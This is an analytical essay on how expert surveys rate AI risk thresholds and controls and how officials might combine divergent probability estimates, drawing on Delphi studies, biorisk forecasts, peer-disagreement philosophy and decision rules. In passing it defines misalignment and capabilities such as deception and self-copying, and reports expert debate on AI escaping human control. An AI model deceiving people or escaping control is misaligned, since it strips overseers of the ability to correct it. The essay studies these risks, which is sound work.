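Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even temporarily until governments take over (−1.03). They also opposed leaving it to governments alone, but less strongly (−0.42). Their answers to another question suggest why. They agreed that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

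The option respondents liked, a panel that might include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, was also the vaguest. The statement did not specify who would appoint the panel, how it would vote or what would happen if its members disagreed as these respondents did. Respondents were neutral on the only proposal that gave each party a definite job, in which governments would set outer bounds and companies would work within them.

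Ojanen and colleagues found a similar distrust of companies. Four-fifths of their panel disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, and a tenth agreed. Only one respondent in that round came from industry, so this result alone could reflect who was asked. The OECD survey makes it more convincing, because more than a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, and respondents still rejected company control more strongly than anything else in the survey.

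Some panelists who disagreed with self-regulation apparently still accepted its tools but objected to relying on them. The Delphi statement described self-regulation as working through technical standards, conformity assessments (checks that a product meets the rules) and codes of practice. When the researchers asked separately what would keep EU rules adaptable, 55% of the panel called setting standards with industry important.

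The Policy Delphi also asked people to rate desirability and probability separately, which helps to distinguish disagreement about a policy from doubt that it will happen. Strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade seemed desirable to 86% of the first-round panel and likely to 28%. New ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels, averaged 4.14 out of 5 for desirability and 2.82 for probability. The experts mostly wanted these policies but doubted they would get them. Few panelists expected severe restrictions on larger AI models, but here the panel also disagreed about desirability, with 48% calling the restrictions desirable, 24% undesirable and 29% neutral. This split could reflect different values or different views of how dangerous large models are.

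An older study found similar difficulty in assigning responsibility. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-round Delphi study run between October 2019 and October 2020, with 41, 26 and 43 usable responses. Experts first suggested ethical problems and remedies. They then rated 52 remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability, and finally each chose up to three of the 15 with the highest combined scores. The researchers had hoped for a consensus on priorities but did not find one. Sixteen of the 43 respondents picked the most popular remedy, methods for systematically testing AI systems. Its supporters disagreed about who should carry out the testing, with answers including "global experts", "Europe" and "industries". They also disagreed about how to recognise success.

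No legislation reached the top 15, which surprised the researchers because governments were then drafting AI laws. The scoring probably contributed to this, because it averaged each remedy's desirability, feasibility and probability. A law that experts wanted but did not expect could therefore lose its place to an education campaign. People in the last round could choose only from those 15. The confidence intervals on the ratings were also wider than many of the gaps between remedies, so the cut-off was partly arbitrary. At least 17 of those who chose in the last round had not given a usable response in the second. The study is good evidence that these experts lacked shared priorities, but it gives little reason to think they opposed regulation.

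Stahl and colleagues suggest that "AI" was too broad a subject. An expert thinking of self-driving cars and one thinking of software that screens job applicants would sensibly choose different remedies. Part of the disagreement would then come from the question, and it might shrink if researchers asked about one kind of system at a time. Stahl and colleagues also think the remedies depend on each other, since a law may rely on a technical standard and the standard on a testing method. Asking experts to rank the remedies forces them to choose between measures that only work together.

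### How safe is safe enough

Respondents to the OECD survey agreed more readily that thresholds need a justification than on what that justification should be. For risk thresholds, they gave mild and almost equal support to expert opinion (0.63), existing thresholds in other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They agreed more strongly that thresholds from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82). For capability thresholds, they preferred threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm (1.05). But they agreed just as strongly that these thresholds are hard to set because there is no consensus on threat models (1.06).

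Much of the disagreement about where to set thresholds comes from a shortage of facts about what a given capability leads to. Better threat models and tests would supply more of these facts and might resolve some of the disagreement. Progress has been slow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes existing thresholds and red lines as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds fairly precise in quantitative terms, and the company had not indicated how it would measure that one. The survey's respondents were not especially keen on quantitative thresholds either, and the statement proposing them drew more neutral answers (32%) than any other.

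Better measurement would not settle everything, though. At a meeting on the survey's early results, summarised by the OECD (2025), some experts distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can investigate, from the level a society should tolerate, which is a value judgement. At the AI Action Summit, participants warned that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide this kind of judgement.

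Choosing a compute threshold involves the same judgement, although a number of operations looks purely technical. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out three options. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations, below the frontier at the time, would be the most cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily. Models at 10²⁵ might already have dangerous capabilities, and models at 10²⁶ would have new ones that are hard to predict. Evidence can show how many models each option would cover and what those models can do, but how many harmless models a regulator should inspect to catch one dangerous one depends on priorities.

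Many respondents seem not to have had a settled view on the number of tiers. They supported a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), with companies reducing risks in between unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate (0.90). Together these make a two-tier system, but the statement proposing it scored 0.02. A single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67, and more than two tiers scored 0.50. Some people may have rejected two tiers because they wanted three, but the statements on numbers of tiers also drew the survey's highest shares of "I don't know", up to 14%, and about a quarter of answers to several of them were neutral. An official could probably choose any reasonable number of tiers without overriding a strong expert opinion.

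Some experts doubt that thresholds are the right tool. Participants at the OECD meeting suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises steeply past some value, as with speed limits, but may not suit other cases. If the danger from AI models grows gradually with their capabilities, models just above and just below a threshold will be about equally risky. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are appropriate, and they accept that 98 statements about how to design thresholds may have implied that they are.

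## How much experts expect risk controls to reduce harm

Two experts may both call outside audits effective even if one expects them to halve a risk and the other expects them to cut it by 5%. A survey that counts agreement records the same answer for both, but officials need to know the size of the effect to weigh it against what the control costs.

Some researchers have asked experts to estimate the chance of a disaster twice, once without extra controls and once with them. Saeri and colleagues did this for 24 kinds of AI risk but did not specify the controls. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and generalists, studied a single risk and named the safeguards. Both panels expected controls to reduce risk substantially, but neither study reports a figure for any single control, such as an audit.

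### Five years with and without new controls

Saeri and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 panelists to judge how much harm various AI risks would do by 2030 in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices and add no new controls specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Panelists were asked to rate only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

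The top level of harm, "catastrophic", covered ten areas. An outcome qualified if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, power outages across several countries or a global collapse of democracy. The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks. The reductions are approximate because the researchers rounded the figures for the second scenario.

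| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, whether people misuse them or the system itself causes the harm. "Misalignment" means that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's goals or values. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems to get ahead.

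The largest falls, in percentage points, were mostly for risks that started high. The researchers offer three possible reasons: experts may find these risks easier to reduce, controls may already be on the way, or a high number may simply have further to fall. Dividing each fall by its starting value adjusts for the third reason. On that measure, four of the five falls are fairly similar, roughly 40% to 50%, and the fall for competitive dynamics is larger. This is surprising, since a company that slows down for safety in a race may lose ground to its rivals. One panelist was more hopeful and thought there were "very easy things industry can do", such as forming a jointly owned insurer through which developers would police each other.

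No risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, citing US guidelines on dam safety. The comparison is a stretch because dam engineers can draw on records of past failures, whereas the researchers describe their figures as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The 24 probabilities cannot be added together to give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could count under several headings, and the panel did not estimate that chance separately.

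### What the panel agreed on

The researchers applied their consensus rule only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Agreement was mostly at the extremes. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating of an actor's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference. The rule requires more than 60% of the panel to choose the median rating. When the median is the top rating, at least half of the panel has chosen it, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

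Panelists were much less united about priorities. When each could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 22.1% chose disinformation. Random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5% on average, so the panel had some shared priorities, but almost three-quarters of panelists left out even the leading risk. The choices also differed from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity, perhaps because everyone could choose it as a concern while only people who knew the subject rated its severity.

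The panel agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, the median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and for the bodies that govern it, including governments, regulators and standards organisations. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the panel considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Respondents to the OECD survey firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone. That is compatible with these ratings, because someone can hold a company responsible for reducing a risk without trusting it to decide how much reduction is enough.

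Some panelists disagreed with this division of responsibility. One argued that regulators are no more responsible for AI fraud than judges are for crime. Another compared a general-purpose model to a knife, whose maker cannot rule out misuse without making it blunt. The question also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm, so two panelists could give a developer the same rating for different reasons. Few panelists came from the organisations that the panel held most responsible. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company and 12 in government.

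MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, lists the need for rules and enforcement to back up developers' voluntary action among the implications that experts "point to". Some panelists called for regulation in their comments, but the questionnaire did not ask the panel to rate any rule or method of enforcement, so this conclusion is largely the researchers' own. It may well be right, but the ratings don't show how much a given rule would help.

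### Controls that nobody named

The Delphi study's main weakness for anyone choosing between controls is that panelists had to decide for themselves which controls to consider. The six people who tested the questionnaire took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic near-term measures, but the full panel's comments showed more varied interpretations.

On cyberattacks, one panelist imagined that attackers and defenders would all have the same AI tools and eventually reach a rough balance. A comment on privacy listed engineering measures, such as collecting less data and switching off records of users' prompts by default. On power centralisation, one person assumed that pragmatic measures would "target safety, not competition" and so do little to stop large companies squeezing out new ones. Another objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear operators do not cut costs on safety.

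Some of this variety is expected because different risks need different controls, but panelists also had different controls in mind for the same risk. On misalignment, one wrote that much of the benefit would come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic security. Another expected current approaches to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Slowing AI progress is a far larger intervention than most people would call pragmatic, so an expert who included it would expect a bigger reduction. Even if these two panelists gave different probabilities, they might have agreed about what each measure would do.

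Panelists also differed over what the controls had to prevent. The financial threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion, which some panelists treated as $20 billion a year over the five years. One of them wrote that AI-enabled scams already cost more than that. On this reading, the catastrophe has already begun, and a control would change the answer only if it reversed existing losses. Another panelist pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would count as a catastrophe on this scale, even if society as a whole were flourishing. A third asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI.

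The researchers had already raised the top level's threshold from $10 billion after their pilot, because some risks cost more than that each year. This was sensible, but the top level still combined very different events. A control that prevents mass deaths might do nothing about scams, and readers cannot tell from a single probability of catastrophe which of the two a panelist had in mind.

Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which controls would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that question. The 44% cut for dangerous capabilities is best read as a general expectation that reasonable efforts would help a good deal. It doesn't measure the effect of audits, incident reporting or any other control that experts favoured in earlier surveys. Averaging the answers doesn't give officials a policy to adopt either, because the several hundred respondents each had to imagine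 their own.

### Named safeguards against one risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, avoids much of this ambiguity. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, more than half of whom had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

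Participants then repeated the estimate under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. One was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Participants also estimated the risk, with and without safeguards, if AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to make a live virus.

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Major economies would also legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

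| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The 1.5% and 0.4% estimates are for different conditions, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the safeguards. The safeguards reduced the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, a cut of 68%. In that scenario, AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards removed 0.85 of them, or about nine-tenths. The experts expected safeguards to cancel most of the extra risk from AI, but not to eliminate epidemics, some of which people could cause without AI.

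These estimates are more useful to an official than the Delphi figures because they refer to measures a government could write into law. But they apply only to the full combination of measures. Keeping weights private is far from universal, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that anyone can use and adapt open models privately, outside any regulatory regime. A country that requires DNA screening but leaves powerful open models available should not assume that its risk would fall to 0.4%. The estimates also don't cover how likely governments are to adopt the safeguards or how well companies would comply.

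AI has already met the condition attached to the 1.5% estimate, which was matching the top team of virologists. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, performing strongly on long-form questions about biological threats.

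Experts judged the safeguards on the assumption that AI could help half of non-experts succeed in a laboratory. Passing a test does not show that AI can do this, and nobody has shown that it can. A later laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from models available in mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial does not settle what current models can do.

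Experts' estimates of the annual risk do not seem to have risen to 1.5% since AI passed the virology test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up study begun after that result, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a nearly identical question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Before learning the results of the laboratory trial, the respondents gave a median estimate of 0.3% for 2028, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. The panel was different and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, but neither change obviously explains why the estimate had not risen. Some respondents may not have known about the test result, and others may have decided that a test AI passed years early was a poor guide to danger. Experts' estimates under a hypothetical condition may differ from their estimates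 once that condition is met, and the same could be true of their estimates for safeguards.

### Why means and medians tell different stories

The two studies' headline figures look far apart, at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic. Part of the gap comes from the time covered, since a constant risk of 0.3% a year amounts to about 1.5% over five years. The events also differ. A wave of cyberattacks costing more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if it killed no one. The remaining difference is that Saeri and colleagues report the mean of their panel's probabilities, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median.

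When probabilities are small, the choice between mean and median can change the result a lot. Suppose that eight of ten experts put a risk at 5% and two put it at 90%. The mean is 22% and the median is 5%. If the two worried experts think a control would halve the risk and the other eight expect it to do nothing, the mean falls to 13%, a cut of about 40%, while the median stays at 5%. An official who saw only one of these measures would conclude that experts expect either a large benefit or none, depending on which it was.

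The Delphi panel was probably less lopsided than that. Saeri and colleagues compared each panelist's severity ratings in the two scenarios, using a test of whether changes run mostly in one direction. The effect sizes ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 across the 24 risks, and they cannot go much above 0.87 under the usual formula. So most panelists whose ratings differed between the scenarios must have expected controls to reduce harm. The size of the reduction is still unclear, because the researchers found that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. The typical panelist could expect a reduction much smaller or much larger than 44%.

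Medians can hide just as much disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. That is a 200-fold difference, far larger than the roughly threefold reduction that the earlier experts expected from safeguards. The median of 0.3% would be the same whether the most worried quarter said 1% or 50%. If that quarter averaged 5%, the mean would be above 1.3%, more than four times the median.

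An official who trusts every expert equally and wants to estimate expected harm should use the mean, because it accounts for the chance that the most worried experts are right. But a few careless answers can raise the mean a lot, especially when panelists have misread the definition of a catastrophe. The median protects against this and describes the middle of the panel, though it ignores how high the highest estimates are.

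The most informative figure for judging a control would be the full distribution of the reductions that individual experts expect. Subtracting one median from another does not give this distribution, because the expert who gave the median answer in the first set may not have given it in the second. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate the distribution for the Delphi panel.

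## The view that disagreement is uncertainty about the facts

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the most worried quarter of forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak at least 200 times higher than the least worried quarter did. The simplest explanation is that nobody knows how large the risk is. The available studies don't settle the question, so experts rely on their own judgement and reach different estimates.

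If this view is right, officials can learn from the spread of expert estimates. When a panel is split between 1% and 20%, an official knows that the average could be badly wrong in either direction, and that finding out more might be worth a good deal of money. But uncertainty alone is no reason to put off a decision. Insurers and engineers routinely act on uncertain estimates, and an official can do the same by combining the experts' judgements and choosing the control that does best given the combined estimate and the spread around it.

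This view also fits part of the pattern in the surveys. Audits and incident reports produce information, so experts who disagree about the size of a risk can all want them, but the right threshold depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

### What disagreement should do to confidence

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two people with the same evidence and equally good judgement, called epistemic peers, reach different conclusions. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, observes that people have limited evidence and don't always respond to it in the best way. Disagreement is a chance to notice a mistake, and Christensen argues that it often requires people to be much less confident than they would otherwise be. *More hope for conciliationism* lists Elga among the early defenders of this position. Under its strictest form, the equal weight view,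 if one peer gives a claim an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, both should move to 50%.

*Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) rejects the equal weight view but describes a case that makes it attractive. Two people own equally reliable thermometers, and one reads 68 degrees while the other reads 72. Neither person has reason to trust a reading just because it came from their own thermometer. Another argument for the view concerns two equally good forecasters who disagree about a long series of events. If each always gives their own answer a 70% chance of being right, each will become convinced that their record is better without checking any outcomes.

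Kelly's main objection is that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance, but two peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. Under the equal weight view, the reasonable answer for both would be 80%. Kelly thinks a person's confidence should depend both on the original evidence and on the fact that peers read it differently. A mathematician whose correct proof is rejected by every colleague should become less sure of it, but the proof is still some evidence for its conclusion.

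Kelly also argues that the equal weight view seems to need the strong assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. If the evidence about an AI catastrophe reasonably permits any estimate from 2% to 10%, an expert who says 2% and one who says 10% may both have reasoned well, and it is unclear why either should change their estimate. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, adds that because many philosophers reject the equal weight view, anyone who accepts it should lose confidence in it.

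Much of this dispute has limited relevance for officials. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only how opinion is distributed among equally competent people should give each opinion equal weight, and many officials are roughly in that position. Kelly also accepts that when a great many peers judge independently, their opinions can outweigh the original evidence. But an official whose staff can read the studies has more information and shouldn't rely only on how many experts hold each view.

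The philosophy also suggests why experts can argue for months and barely change their minds, without anyone being stubborn or dishonest. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe probably disagrees with a sceptic about many related questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether companies will notice warning signs. Someone who thinks the sceptic is wrong about most of those won't regard the sceptic as a peer on the final question, so the equal weight view doesn't require them to give the sceptic's opinion equal weight.

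### Combining the judgements

The usual way to combine probabilities is a weighted average, which statisticians call a linear pool:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is the weight given to that expert, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean. Another method converts each probability to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. This reduces the influence of very high estimates when most of the others are low.

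Suppose a quarter of a panel puts a risk at 20% and everyone else puts it at 1%. The mean is 5.75%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 2.2%, and the median is 1%.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But if there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 20%, that possibility alone adds 5 percentage points to the overall probability, so anyone weighing costs against benefits still needs the mean. Averaging the odds makes more sense if the experts are giving noisy estimates of one true value and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

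Both methods, with equal weights, assume that the experts are equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to weight them by their performance on test questions. The researchers know the answers to these questions, or will soon, but the experts do not. For each one, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score C measures how well the results fit this pattern:

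C = the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in range i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. With 20 questions, an expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four ranges fits perfectly and scores 1. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow might have 5, 5, 5 and 5, and score about 0.0001. Cooke's method multiplies C by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

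Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk controls. Researchers could ask experts how many incidents companies will report next year, or how well new models will score on a benchmark, and check the answers within months. But an expert who answers those questions well may still be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### A worked decision

This example uses the same panel and assumes that the harm would cost 100 units and that a control costing 3 units would halve its probability. If the risk is 20%, the expected loss is 20 units without the control and 13 with it, made up of 10 from the remaining risk and 3 for the control. The last column of the table gives the 20% estimate a weight of one quarter and the 1% estimate a weight of three quarters.

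| Expected loss | If the risk is 20% | If the risk is 1% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20 | 1 | 5.75 |
| Control | 13 | 3.5 | 5.875 |
| Whichever is better | 13 | 1 | 4 |

On average, the control prevents 2.875 units of harm and costs 3, so it fails narrowly. It would be worth its cost if the combined probability were above 6%. On a panel of 20, five experts would give a probability of 20%. If one more of the 20 did so, the average would rise to 6.7% and the control would pass. An official should be wary of any calculation that a single expert can reverse, and should give more weight to the narrow margin than to the result.

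The last row of the table shows the value of finding out which group is right before deciding. An official who knew this would adopt the control only if the risk was 20%, and the average loss would fall from 5.75 to 4. Decision theorists call the difference, 1.75 units, the value of perfect information. It is the most anyone should pay for research on this question, and more than half the cost of the control.

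Real research is less reliable. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of pointing to the right group. If it points to the high estimate, the combined probability rises to about 12% and the control is clearly worth having. If it points to the low estimate, the probability falls to about 2.5% and the control isn't worth having. The study is then worth about 1 unit. Both figures assume that the answer arrives before the harm does, and any harm during the wait reduces them.

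### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Using the weighted average assumes that if a quarter of experts say 20%, there is a one-in-four chance that 20% is right. But the share depends on who was invited and who replied. Half the members of a different panel might have said 20%, or none.

Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't use the shares. Under this rule, the official chooses the option whose worst regret is smallest. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice available in hindsight. If the official goes without the control and the risk turns out to be 20%, the regret is 20 − 13 = 7. If the official adopts the control and the risk turns out to be 1%, the regret is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. The official therefore adopts the control.

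So two sensible methods give opposite answers from the same opinions. Minimax regret ignores how many experts hold each view, so it would favour the control even if 99 experts in 100 said 1%. Someone has to decide which estimates are credible enough to include, and a single eccentric estimate can determine the result.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed a broader approach called robust decision making. It is designed for what they call deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts calculate how a proposed policy would perform under many different assumptions. They look for the conditions under which it does badly, revise the policy to deal with them, and test it again. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well across the range of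 assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any one set. Experts don't have to agree on a probability first.

In the worked example, an analyst might also doubt that the control halves the risk. If the risk is 20%, the control pays for itself as long as it cuts the risk by at least 15%. If the risk is 5%, it has to cut the risk by at least 60%. If the risk is 1%, the control loses money even if it eliminates the risk. The control is therefore hardest to justify when the risk is low, and the analyst would look for a version that costs less in that case.

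Suppose a lighter control costs 0.5 units and cuts the risk by a fifth. Its expected loss is 16.5 if the risk is 20% and 1.3 if it is 1%, which averages 5.1. That average is lower than for either of the original options, and the worst regret is 3.5, half that of doing nothing. The full control still has the smallest worst regret, so the official has to choose between a lower average loss and a smaller worst regret. The official could also start with the lighter control and tighten it if research pointed to a high risk, provided the rule could be changed.

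Robust decision making has limits too. Analysts can test a policy only against futures they have thought of, and what counts as doing "reasonably well" is partly a value judgement.

### Agreement among experts who share a mistake

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so a narrow spread of opinion does not show that they know a lot, even if a wide spread shows how little they know. AI matched a top team of virologists more than five years before most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study expected it to.

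Experts often make the same mistake because they read the same papers, talk to the same colleagues and learn from the same few test results. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, 100 experts are equivalent to about 2 independent opinions. Even with a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to less than 5. Adding more people from the same circle barely helps, because their shared error stays in the average. Nobody knows the correlation for AI experts, so an official can't calculate how many independent opinions a panel of 272 is equivalent to, but it is probably far fewer than 272.

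The spread of answers can also make experts seem to know less about the facts than they do. Saeri and colleagues' panelists disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what counted as a catastrophe. An average of answers to different questions does not estimate any particular quantity, and better evidence about AI would not make those answers converge.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

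Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers can justify a probability from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. There are no comparable past events and no accepted theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters can only use their own judgement.

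Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that pooling such estimates makes them more accurate, because most forecasters may share the same biases.

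They also argue that track records can't show whom to trust. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that showing this person does worse than a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those totals depend heavily on the assumptions that the two forecasters judge different events and that only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer events. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and those estimates are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens. Researchers can therefore detect a habit of overestimating the chance of rare events. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at judging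 other rare events may not carry over to judging the risk of human extinction caused by AI.

Their last argument is about legitimacy. They argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, for example when it limits the release of open AI models, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough justification. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

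The best reply is that officials judge the risk even when they refuse to use numbers. In the worked example, an official who accepts the estimates of the control's cost and effect but rejects the control on balance is acting as though the risk is below 6%. Writing the figure down at least lets other people challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. They leave the argument for that claim to a later essay, but it can't rest on past cases of extinction caused by AI either.

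Narayanan and Kapoor's test for a good policy also favours one side. If the risk is negligible, the control in the example costs 3 units and prevents almost nothing, so it fails no matter how many experts think the risk is 20%, and in effect the lowest estimate decides the result. A reader commenting below the essay makes the same point, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof belongs with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That position is respectable, but it is a value judgement and doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

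Still, much of the objection holds. No official should adopt or reject an expensive control because the average estimate was 5.75% and the break-even point was 6%. Unreliable estimates are safer to use as a range. If a control is worth having at both 1% and 20%, the official doesn't need to know which estimate is right. If the answer changes somewhere in between, the official knows which question to research. The objection applies much less to nearer-term and more measurable outcomes, such as economic effects or performance on particular tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree people can usefully forecast.

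### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most prominent attempt to present expert disagreement to governments. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor was one of its writers, and Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were senior advisers. Hinton and Russell have warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. The report makes no policy recommendations.

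Bengio and colleagues mostly treat disagreement as uncertainty about facts, and try to identify which facts. Some experts think it implausible that AI systems could escape human control for good, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Bengio and colleagues trace this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Similarly, they explain economists' disagreement about jobs as partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. This is more useful to an official than being told only that experts are divided, because it identifies what research would have to find out.

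Where the report has numbers, it sometimes gives separate figures for different groups. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on month-long research projects, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. If so, part of the gap between the groups may come from disagreement about whether AI will become that capable, rather than about what would happen afterwards.

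The report uses four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes all four as plausible and recommends planning for several, an approach similar to robust decision making. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in controls that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The worked example includes both errors, with a regret of 2.5 for acting when the risk is low and 7 for failing to act when it is high.

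The report gives officials less help in judging how large those two regrets are. On loss of control, it describes what "some" and "others" believe, but not how many experts hold each view or what probabilities they would give. This avoids the false precision that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, but officials can't tell whether the sceptics are a small minority or half the field. The explanation of why experts disagree is also the writers' own interpretation of the debate. Two experts who expect the same things of future AI systems could still disagree about restricting them if one has more to lose from the restriction.

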